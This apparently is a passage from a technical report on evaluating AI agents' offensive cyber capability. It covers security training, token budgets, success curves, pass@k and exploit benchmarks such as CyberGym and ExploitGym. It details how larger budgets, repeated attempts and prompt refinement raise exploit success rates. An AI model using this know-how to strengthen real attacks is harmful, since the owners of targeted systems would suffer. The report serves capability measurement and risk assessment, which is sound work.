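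Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy puzzles because the model solved harder ones too rarely to learn from them. It tended to earn only the smaller rewards for correct formatting and working code. On picoCTF, an outside benchmark with many kinds of puzzle, the version trained without hints improved by one percentage point, while two versions trained with hints improved by 11 points. Most picoCTF tasks came with files that the agent couldn't process well, which limited the possible gain.

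Normann and colleagues have the strongest evidence of improvement, from 120 runs before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of runs that succeeded within 20 rounds from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning was in reliability. After fine-tuning, the model solved two scenarios in only four and five of ten runs, and after reinforcement learning it solved both every time. The team wrote that it knew of no earlier work that applied this kind of reinforcement learning to an interactive security task, but Kong's and Muzsai's teams had both done so in 2025.

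In the same study, Normann and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions, once with the full reasoning included and once with it removed. The model trained with the reasoning solved 73.2% of 500 held-out practice runs, while the one trained without it solved 56.4% of 500. Both sets of training examples had the same tool calls, so the gain came from the reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning gave mixed results. It raised the number of CTF tasks Qwen3-32B solved from 71 to 108 in *Cyber-Zero* and to 103 with CTF-Dojo, which used about a twentieth as many trajectories. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned their model on expert walkthroughs, its scores didn't change. One possible reason for the difference is that the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo trajectories were in the format of the test scaffold, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the scaffold rather than from better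 security reasoning.

### General ability or security training?

One view is that offensive skill comes mainly from general training in reasoning and code. On this view, an agent that can read an unfamiliar program and debug its own work already has much of what it needs to find a flaw. Another view is that attacking requires habits and knowledge that ordinary software work rarely teaches, because programmers usually try to make a program behave as intended rather than look for inputs its author never considered, as an attacker does.

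Wang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models specialised for software engineering (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and OpenHands-LM) on CyberGym. All had done well on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but none reproduced more than 2.0% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. This shows that skill at repairing software doesn't guarantee skill at triggering its flaws. Determining whether the specialised training helped, hurt or made no difference would require comparing these models with the ones they were built from.

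In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a software-engineering model built on Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the CTF tasks, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that specialisation solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, which the researchers traced to basic failures to follow instructions. After the same security training, the 7-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM and Qwen2.5 models scored almost the same (16.7% and 16.8%), and the 32-billion-parameter models scored 26.3% and 27.9%.

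The software specialisation therefore hurt performance at first and gave no lasting advantage. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging and code-completion skills don't transfer to security, but this goes too far, because a model that has stopped following instructions would fail at many tasks, not just security ones. Their result is good evidence against narrow training on one kind of software task, but little evidence for or against broad training in reasoning and code.

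The privilege-escalation experiment supports both views. With security training, a 4-billion-parameter model beat two larger models, Qwen3 14B with thinking switched on (51.7%) and Gemma 4 31B (80.8%). Its training covered ten of the 12 kinds of scenario, though with different programs, passwords and file locations, and it solved those ten in every run. But Normann and colleagues deliberately left out weaknesses that allow escape from a software container. The trained model succeeded on these in only two of ten runs, while Gemma and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all ten without the researchers' training. The likely explanation, they write, is that the small model knew too little about containers, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has.

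Security made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks used to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, while coding made up 68%. All of the security tasks involved reproducing vulnerabilities. The Pro version scored 94.0% on CyberGym, up from 40.0% for its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5 Pro. On ExploitGym, which tests a skill that the security tasks didn't directly reward, the score rose from 0.2% to 17.8%.

This compares two generations of model, so it can't isolate the effect of the security tasks. The newer model also scored 71.9% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, compared with 19.0% for the older one, so its general ability improved a great deal too. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym environments it considered flawed, so its 94.0% isn't directly comparable with other published scores.

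The smaller MiMo-V2.6 Flash scored 95.1% on CyberGym, matching Pro, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym. Practice on vulnerability reproduction may have been enough for both models to master that task, while exploitation may have depended more on the larger model's general ability. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), another report on security-trained models, also separates the two skills, basing its numerical comparisons on CyberGym and CTF tasks and using exploit development only to probe its models' limits.

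Security training seems to make a model much better at tasks like those it practised, while general ability seems to matter more for unfamiliar ones. The strongest evidence for the role of general ability comes from leading commercial models, whose training is the hardest to examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full mix of tasks and rewards they use in reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how many of those tasks involve security, whether they include exploitation, or how much they contribute to the final scores. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every privilege-escalation run without Normann's training, but it may have had plenty of security practice at Anthropic.

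A developer could test the two views by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on a mix that includes security tasks and the other with extra coding tasks in their place. The developer would then compare the copies on types of vulnerability that neither was trained on. For MiMo, this would mean replacing only 4% of the tasks.

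## Setting the token budget and reading the success curve

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task. A tester who caps each attempt therefore needs to know how many failures the cap caused. Recording how many tokens each success took and plotting the success rate against tokens helps a lot.

### The cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve in two steps. Let s_i be the final score of attempt i (1 or 0 on a CTF task), and let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one attempt is

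S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for a whole test is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ S_i(t)

Suppose an agent makes five attempts, each capped at 50 million tokens, and succeeds in three of them, after 1 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens. The success curve steps up to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 6 million and 60% at 30 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, the tester would have reported a success rate of 20%.

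The two failures are harder to interpret. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats capped attempts as censored data, as in survival statistics. The tester observes min(T, C), where T is the effort the agent needed to succeed and C is the cap. A failure at the cap shows only that T is larger than C. The agent may have needed 51 million tokens, or it may have failed with any number of tokens.

To judge whether a curve was still rising when the test ended, McFadyen and colleagues compare success at the cap with success at half the cap:

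g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, g is (60 − 40) / 0.301, or about 66 points. That estimate depends on one late success in five attempts, which is far too little data to trust. The researchers call growth weak if g is below 1 point.

Reading the curve off one set of long attempts saves money, but it assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, notes that an agent may plan around its budget if it knows what it is (METR, 2026). An agent expecting 50 million tokens might spend the first 2 million exploring, while one expecting only 2 million might try its best guess at once. The curve would then understate what an agent can achieve when capped at 2 million tokens. METR says it is unclear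 how large this effect is in practice. A tester can check by running a few attempts with the smaller cap and comparing their success rate with the curve.

### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, small token budgets were mostly enough for testing. Older models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens raised the cost without producing many more solutions. That had changed by March 2026, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on joint work with the security company Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

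With token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, the newer models succeeded more often and solved some tasks that no model had solved before. Older models also improved, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks many times.

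McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI data on 71 CTF tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model made five attempts per task, with feedback from the test environment on whether it had succeeded. By the 1-point standard, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Under that standard, a model needed only two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens to count as still improving. Each model made 355 attempts (five at each of 71 tasks), so one extra success in that range gives a growth rate of 0.94 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and two give 1.9. The result shows that 50 million tokens was not quite enough for any of the ten models, but some of them may have had very little left to gain.

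Other subjects gave different results. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair test, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget to 30 million tokens, and scores rose by 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Security tasks usually allow this, which would explain why large budgets help with them.

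The July report also says that models solved about 8% of tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. This doesn't independently confirm the March figure, because both reports and the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues draw on the same AISI task suite. Of 71 tasks, 8% is about six.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency on CTF tasks

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what newer models do better. They estimated how reach, reliability and efficiency changed between the oldest and newest model, adjusting for the difficulty of each task:

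- **Reach.** On a task of average difficulty, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to succeed in at least two of five attempts.
- **Reliability.** On the tasks within a model's reach, the share of successful attempts rose by about 22 points.
- **Efficiency.** The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution. On the 27 tasks within every model's reach, it needed about 40% as many.

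Gains in reach and reliability were larger on the harder tasks. The researchers conclude that progress across all the subjects they studied came mainly from reach and reliability, while efficiency improved less consistently. That conclusion understates the efficiency gains on security tasks, because efficiency improved more on the CTF tasks than on any other benchmark in the analysis. But the efficiency measure counts only output tokens, and most of a token budget is used to re-read earlier text.

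Reach and reliability are also hard to separate with five attempts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts. If its success rate rises to 50%, that chance becomes 81%. The analysis would often record this as a gain in reach, even though the model has only become more reliable at a task it could already solve.

Newer models also had steeper success curves. Release date was only weakly related to the budget at which a model's success rate first passed 5%, but very closely related to how fast success rose after that. Models therefore differ little at low budgets and more at higher ones, so a test with a low token cap will underestimate recent progress. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

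### Why extending the line is risky

In its March report, AISI wrote that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over log₂(50/2) ≈ 4.64 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

Two points can't show whether the relationship is a straight line. Extending the line through them gives a success rate of 35% at 100 million tokens and 50% at about 660 million. But it also gives a rate below zero at 1 million tokens and above 100% beyond about 410 billion, so it can't hold everywhere.

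A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that as many attempts succeed between 2 million and 4 million tokens as between 25 million and 50 million. The shape of the curve depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. If a suite has many tasks that need 30 million tokens and few that need 80 million, the curve will flatten after 50 million even if the model could continue without difficulty.

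Evidence is mixed on whether gains from larger token budgets hold steady or flatten. On the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, progress grew with the logarithm of the token budget up to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of four agent systems on four benchmarks, found that agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens but eventually gained less from each tenfold increase.

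*AgentXploit* (2026) tests attacks on the software of AI agents. Quadrupling the token cap of OpenAI's Codex agent raised its success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%, an average of 3.7 points per doubling. When the researchers instead gave Codex the same cap as their own system on each task, it reached 46.3%. If the matched caps were much larger than the quadrupled ones, the curve had already flattened. The researchers' own system scored 59.3%, so the token budget alone didn't explain the difference.

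### Tokens and human working time

A tester can also estimate the budget from the length of the task. AISI took the cheapest successful attempt by any model on each of 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ≈ c × (human time)^α

where c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while the short ones still get a full attempt.

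AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. It is too loose for setting a cap, since its round numbers rise faster than the power law. Even with α = 1, a 40-hour task needs only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or 12 million if the one-minute task needs 5,000.

The fitted exponent may also be too low. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so a long task that needs 500 million tokens would be missing. Leaving out the long tasks that need the most tokens makes token use appear to grow more slowly with task length than it does.

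Human time is also an imperfect guide to how many tokens a single task needs. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between expert-rated difficulty and token use in coding (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings). About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The AISI relationship covers a much wider range of task lengths, which makes a trend easier to see, but AISI reports wide variation around that trend. A tester can use the trend to choose a rough starting budget for a suite, with a good margin for individual tasks.

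### How the budget changes the time horizon

If longer tasks need more tokens, a model's measured time horizon depends on the token cap. For one recent model, AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same change increased it from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

This sevenfold rise is smaller than the power law alone would allow. With 20 times as many tokens, an agent would have enough for tasks 20 times as long if α is 1, and about 70 times as long if α is 0.7. Something other than tokens must also limit the horizon. It is probably reliability, since the power law describes the success that uses the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success in 80% of attempts. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematical programming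 puzzles, where tokens used per correct answer mostly grew more slowly than human solving time, and falling reliability limited the models on long problems.

The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher cap and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

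Suppose, for example, that a year-old model has a horizon of 5 minutes with either token cap, because it gets stuck long before it runs out of tokens. A new model has a horizon of 2 hours with the small cap and 14 hours with the large one. The horizon then grows 24-fold in a year (4.6 doublings) with the small cap and 168-fold (7.4 doublings) with the large one. The trend is 61% steeper with the large cap, even though the two models are the same.

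The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. To estimate a horizon, AISI fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success p falls as human time h grows. Such a curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln h))

where a and b are fitted to the results. Setting p to 0.8 gives a horizon of e^((a − 1.386)/b). If a model does almost as well on the longest tasks as on the shortest, b is close to zero and the horizon becomes enormous or impossible to calculate.

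The AI Security Institute ran into this problem in May 2026, when it wrote that success rates were too high to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which pulls extreme values of a and b towards moderate ones. This produces a finite horizon, but its length depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the suite. The 2-hour figure is also puzzling, because in May Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The July figure may come from the fitted trend rather than the best single model. The budget clearly has a large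 effect on horizons, but the exact number of hours is not very reliable.

A separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, with 2 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised that task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short online summary of the research.

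Rerunning only the failures with a larger token budget exaggerates the budget's effect, because it also gives the model a second chance. A model that solves a task half the time would reach a 75% success rate if the tester reran its failures with the same budget. A fairer test would rerun the failures with both the original and the larger budget and compare the results.

### ExploitGym and the two-hour limit

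Wang and colleagues limited ExploitGym by time instead of tokens, giving the agent one two-hour attempt at each of 898 tasks. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it, but not the fix.

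In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program's data sits in memory. They then reran each agent's successful tasks with the defences on. The last column shows how many of those tasks still succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Defences on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
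| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. To test the effect of more time, the researchers ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after two hours, with no clear plateau, so the original limit was too short for it.

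Adding the six-hour runs brought the number of tasks that at least one agent solved to 239. The published overlaps imply that agents had solved 190 in the two-hour runs, so the six-hour runs added 49. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, agents may have solved some of those 49 because they had a second try, not because they had more time.

The time limit also doesn't explain most of the failures. Mythos Preview failed 741 of 898 tasks but reached the limit on only about 216 (24% of the total), so at least 70% of its failures ended earlier. Many of Opus 4.7's did too. It averaged 14 minutes per task and often stopped early because it had decided that the flaw was impossible to exploit. It may sometimes have been right, since some tasks have no known working exploit. Safety training also lowered some scores, with GPT-5.4 refusing 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refusing 23.

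A time limit also has drawbacks. Two models given the same two hours may use very different numbers of tokens, because the limit includes the time programs take to compile as well as the time the model spends thinking, and because a model on faster hardware gets more done.

### Telling inability from early stopping

The most direct test of a token cap's effect is to remove the cap. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this outside security, in a study of whether agents could turn their own skills into cheap, reusable programs. Its 5-million-token budget had ended 21 of 60 runs. The study repeated those 21, telling the agent it had the same budget but letting it continue after the tokens ran out. In the original results, 48 of the 60 runs did clearly worse than the underlying model working directly, compared with 47 when the new runs were included. The cap had hurt some runs, but it wasn't the main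 reason for the poor results.

Raising a time limit can also show whether a model lacked time or ability. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption schemes, reports that Claude Mythos 5 solved 42 of 49 first-tier tasks with a two-hour limit and 47 with a sixteen-hour limit. One attack took 8.9 hours to finish, so the shorter limit had hidden the model's ability to solve that task. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run attacks but gave it no new ability in cryptanalysis.

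The model still failed 386 tasks across the benchmark with either limit, but not all of these were failures of reasoning. In some, its method was sound but needed more computation than sixteen hours allowed. Others were full-strength ciphers, included as controls, that have no known practical attack.

A flat success curve is also ambiguous. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. According to McFadyen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Caps on turns, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can also flatten a curve, so the tester has to read how the unsuccessful attempts ended before attributing the plateau to the model.

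The evidence that a model can't solve a task depends as much on the number of attempts as on the token budget. If a model fails all five of its attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is no higher than 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row. At 50 million tokens per attempt, few testers can afford that many attempts for every task.

Testers can save money by not repeating tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the success rate is below about 1%. In AISI's tests, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. Those tests used public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, and savings would probably be smaller for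 long security tasks, which testers already repeat only a few times. The savings could pay for higher token caps on the hardest tasks.

The right cap also depends on what the tester wants to know. AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. To estimate the most a model can do, it is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the cap until the model's performance stops improving. A tester interested in what an attack would cost can use cost per success to choose a cap. A published score should come with its cap, the number of attempts and the share of failures that hit the cap, so that readers can tell what the score measures.

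## Dividing a fixed budget between long and repeated attempts

A tester with a budget of 50 million tokens per task can give the agent one attempt with all of them or ten independent attempts with 5 million each. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned about the target and correct its mistakes. A new attempt loses that knowledge, but earlier mistakes don't carry over to it, and only one of the ten has to succeed.

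### Pass@k and how it misleads

Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k for an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, so a 10% success rate becomes about 65% over ten attempts. The formula applies to one task at a time, but published scores are usually averages over many tasks. These three imaginary suites of 100 tasks all have the same average:

| Suite | Average success, one attempt | Expected tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
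|---|---:|---:|
| Every task has a 10% chance | 10% | 65 |
| 20 tasks have a 50% chance, 80 have none | 10% | 20 |
| 10 tasks always succeed, 90 never do | 10% | 10 |

Putting the 10% average into the formula would give 65% for all three suites. In the last suite, nine of the ten attempts at each task are wasted. To avoid the mistake of using the average in the formula, a tester has to repeat each task, estimate pass@k for each one, and then average the estimates.

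The standard estimate for a task with c successes in n attempts is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is one minus the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded are all failures. With three successes in 12 attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. Using p = 3/12 in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 76%, and this method underestimates on average. If k equals n, the estimate is 100% when any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, so it can depend entirely on one lucky attempt.

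The same ambiguity makes it impossible to tell from an average success curve whether one long attempt or many short ones would solve more tasks. In AISI's example from the previous section, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The tester could instead split the 50 million tokens into 25 attempts of 2 million. If the model has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, the short attempts solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the long one. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, they solve only 5%.

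### Splitting a budget outside security

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. They excluded their two security benchmarks because they had reused older data from a less controlled set-up. The closest evidence therefore comes from TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. In both, as in security work, the agent runs commands and changes its environment.

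| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

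Splitting the budget into repeated attempts helped a lot on the two question-answering tests, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model has no tools and can produce a complete answer quickly. On terminal and software tasks, it helped only a little, and only at budgets near the top of the tested range. At smaller budgets, ten short attempts did worse than one long attempt, presumably because each short attempt ran out of tokens before making useful progress.

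Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts on all five benchmarks. The trend was strongest on TerminalBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer tasks with ten short attempts than with one long one. Each trend is based on only six models, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The pattern is plausible, though, because a model that recovers from its own mistakes has less need to start over.

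These scores also assume that someone can tell which of the ten attempts succeeded. This is often easy in security testing, since a flag is either right or wrong. But a programmer with ten candidate repairs and no good tests would have to guess which one works.

### Repeated attempts at real vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark with one attempt at each, and 66.7% with 30 attempts.

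The two scores are not directly comparable, because the single attempt had a $2 limit and the 30 attempts did not. The limit may not have mattered much on average, because the 30 attempts cost about $45 in total, or $1.50 each. But some of the extra successes may have come from unusually long attempts that the $2 limit would have stopped.

Thirty attempts failed to reproduce a third of the vulnerabilities. If every vulnerability had a 28.9% chance of success per attempt, they would have reproduced more than 99.9%, so the chances must vary greatly between tasks. Anthropic found the same pattern for previously unreported flaws. Sonnet 4.5 found one in 5% of projects with a single attempt and in over 33% with 30, whereas a uniform 5% chance per attempt would have given 79%.

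A better model can outperform a weaker one that gets many more attempts. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than the older Opus 4.1 did with ten. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym with one attempt per task.

Repeated attempts can use different scaffolds. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds, at about $2 per task for each. The share of tasks solved by at least one scaffold was 18.4%, nearly double the best result from a single scaffold. They interpret this as evidence that the scaffolds complement each other. They may be right, but four attempts in the same scaffold would also have solved more tasks than one, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much using different scaffolds contributed.

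Short attempts cannot replace long ones on every task. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model in AISI's tests completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million would therefore have produced no complete intrusions. It would probably also lower success rates on the roughly 8% of AISI's shorter tasks that models solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

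### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison on security tasks. It examines how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 2024 model without reasoning training, and was tested on 36 puzzles from a high-school competition. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds at each puzzle, it solved 58% on average.

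The researchers tried five ways to spend the computation:

- **Fresh attempts.** The agent starts again from the same prompt.
- **More rounds.** Each attempt can run for longer.
- **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the model reads the failed trajectory and rewrites the prompt for the next attempt.
- **Self-training.** The model trains on its own successful attempts at separate practice puzzles.
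- **Workflow refinement.** The model redesigns the agent's scaffold, again using the practice puzzles.

Prompt refinement worked best, raising the score by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%. Fresh attempts and more rounds also helped considerably, with diminishing returns. Prompt refinement probably did better because it combines their advantages, letting the agent abandon its old line of attack but keep a lesson from the failure. Its score is imprecise, though, because one puzzle is worth almost three percentage points and each prompt depends on the failures before it, so the researchers couldn't average over many combinations of attempts as they did for ordinary pass@k.

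More rounds often failed to help because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. Long histories also filled its context window, and the scaffold had no good way to shorten them. Both problems are reasons to restart, but they are less serious for recent models with compaction. Longer attempts have therefore probably become more effective relative to repeated ones, as they have outside security.

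Longer self-training raised the model's success rate on single attempts at the practice puzzles (pass@1), but lowered its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in many attempts. The attempts had become too similar, and repeated attempts only help if the agent sometimes tries something different.

Wei and colleagues also point out that some targets don't allow repeated attempts. An attacker can restart a program on their own machine as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, which leaves the next attempt in a worse position. For targets like that, the success rate of a single attempt is what matters, and a high pass@30 is weak evidence of danger.

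### What feedback adds

Within one attempt, an agent can often submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and continue. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by running two versions of each non-security task. In one, the agent learned whether each submission was correct, while in the other it saw only a message that its answer had been saved. Both versions gave credit if any submission was correct.

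Resubmitting helped even without feedback. Between the first and last submissions, success on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 12.7 percentage points without feedback and 16.0 with it. On TerminalBench, the gains were 8.4 and 12.4 points. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench. It did seem to save effort on TerminalBench, where agents achieved 90% of the gain within five submissions with feedback and 14 without it.

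The largest effect was on Humanity's Last Exam, at 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A terminal agent can run its program to see whether it is wrong, so an extra message from the tester adds less than it does for a model answering an exam question, which has no other way to find out.

Security agents can usually check their own work because a failed attack tends to produce a visible result, such as an error message or a program that keeps running. Without such a signal, an agent may treat an unfinished task as complete and stop early, or keep changing an answer that was already right. On SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the agent kept submitting much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

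Feedback can also be incomplete. A CyberGym agent can test whether its input crashes the vulnerable program, but not whether it also crashes the repaired one. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs from their tests that crashed both. Many of these would have looked like successes to the agent, so it had no reason to spend more tokens on them.

A tester should report what feedback the agent received after each submission. In the CTF data behind AISI's success curves, agents were told when they had succeeded. That is realistic if the goal is to open a protected file, since the attacker can see whether it opened, but less so if the attacker can't tell a real result from a false one.

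### What compaction may lose

A 50-million-token attempt requires compaction. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

To estimate how often this happens, suppose that each turn adds 1,500 tokens, as in the invented example at the start of this report, and that each summary shrinks the history to 10,000 tokens. The history then takes 80 turns to grow back to 130,000 tokens. The model reads an average of 70,000 tokens per turn, so each cycle uses about 5.6 million. An attempt with 50 million tokens would go through eight or nine summaries, while ten attempts with 5 million each would need none.

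Details the agent learned early can be lost in any later summary. If each summary keeps a particular detail 95% of the time, the detail has a 66% chance of surviving eight summaries. Exact strings are an obvious risk, because the agent can't use a password if the summary records only that one was found in a configuration file. Summaries also need to record failed ideas, or the agent may use another million tokens on something it has already ruled out.

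How often this happens is unclear. McFadyen's team used compaction in every run, so their results don't show how it affects performance. A tester could measure the loss by running a model with a large context window twice, summarizing early in one run and late in the other, and comparing how often the agent repeats failed commands. Saving important findings in a file would help, provided the agent reads it.

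### Using cost per success to choose a stopping point

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, because a success rate doesn't show whether an attack is affordable. The measure divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time at $10 per attempt has a cost per success of $100. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) earlier defined a similar measure for language models in general. Irregular considers expected cost per success most relevant when attackers can choose among many targets, retry without consequences and need only an occasional success.

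The measure depends on the cap, which is the number of tokens after which the tester stops an attempt. For example, five of ten attempts at a task might succeed, after 4, 5, 6, 8 and 20 million tokens, while the other five run until they reach the cap.

| Cap (million tokens) | Successes | Total tokens used (million) | Tokens per success (million) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | none succeed |
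| 4 | 1 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 57 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 71 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 143 | 28.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 293 | 58.6 |

With a very low cap, the tester pays for attempts that end just before they would have succeeded. Raising the cap brings in those successes and lowers the average cost. Beyond 8 million tokens, the average cost rises because most of the extra spending goes to attempts that will never succeed. AISI, using token caps, and Irregular, using turn caps, each found this fall and rise on their own difficult tasks. They attribute the rise to agents that have already made a fatal error, are following a useless path or face a problem they can't solve.

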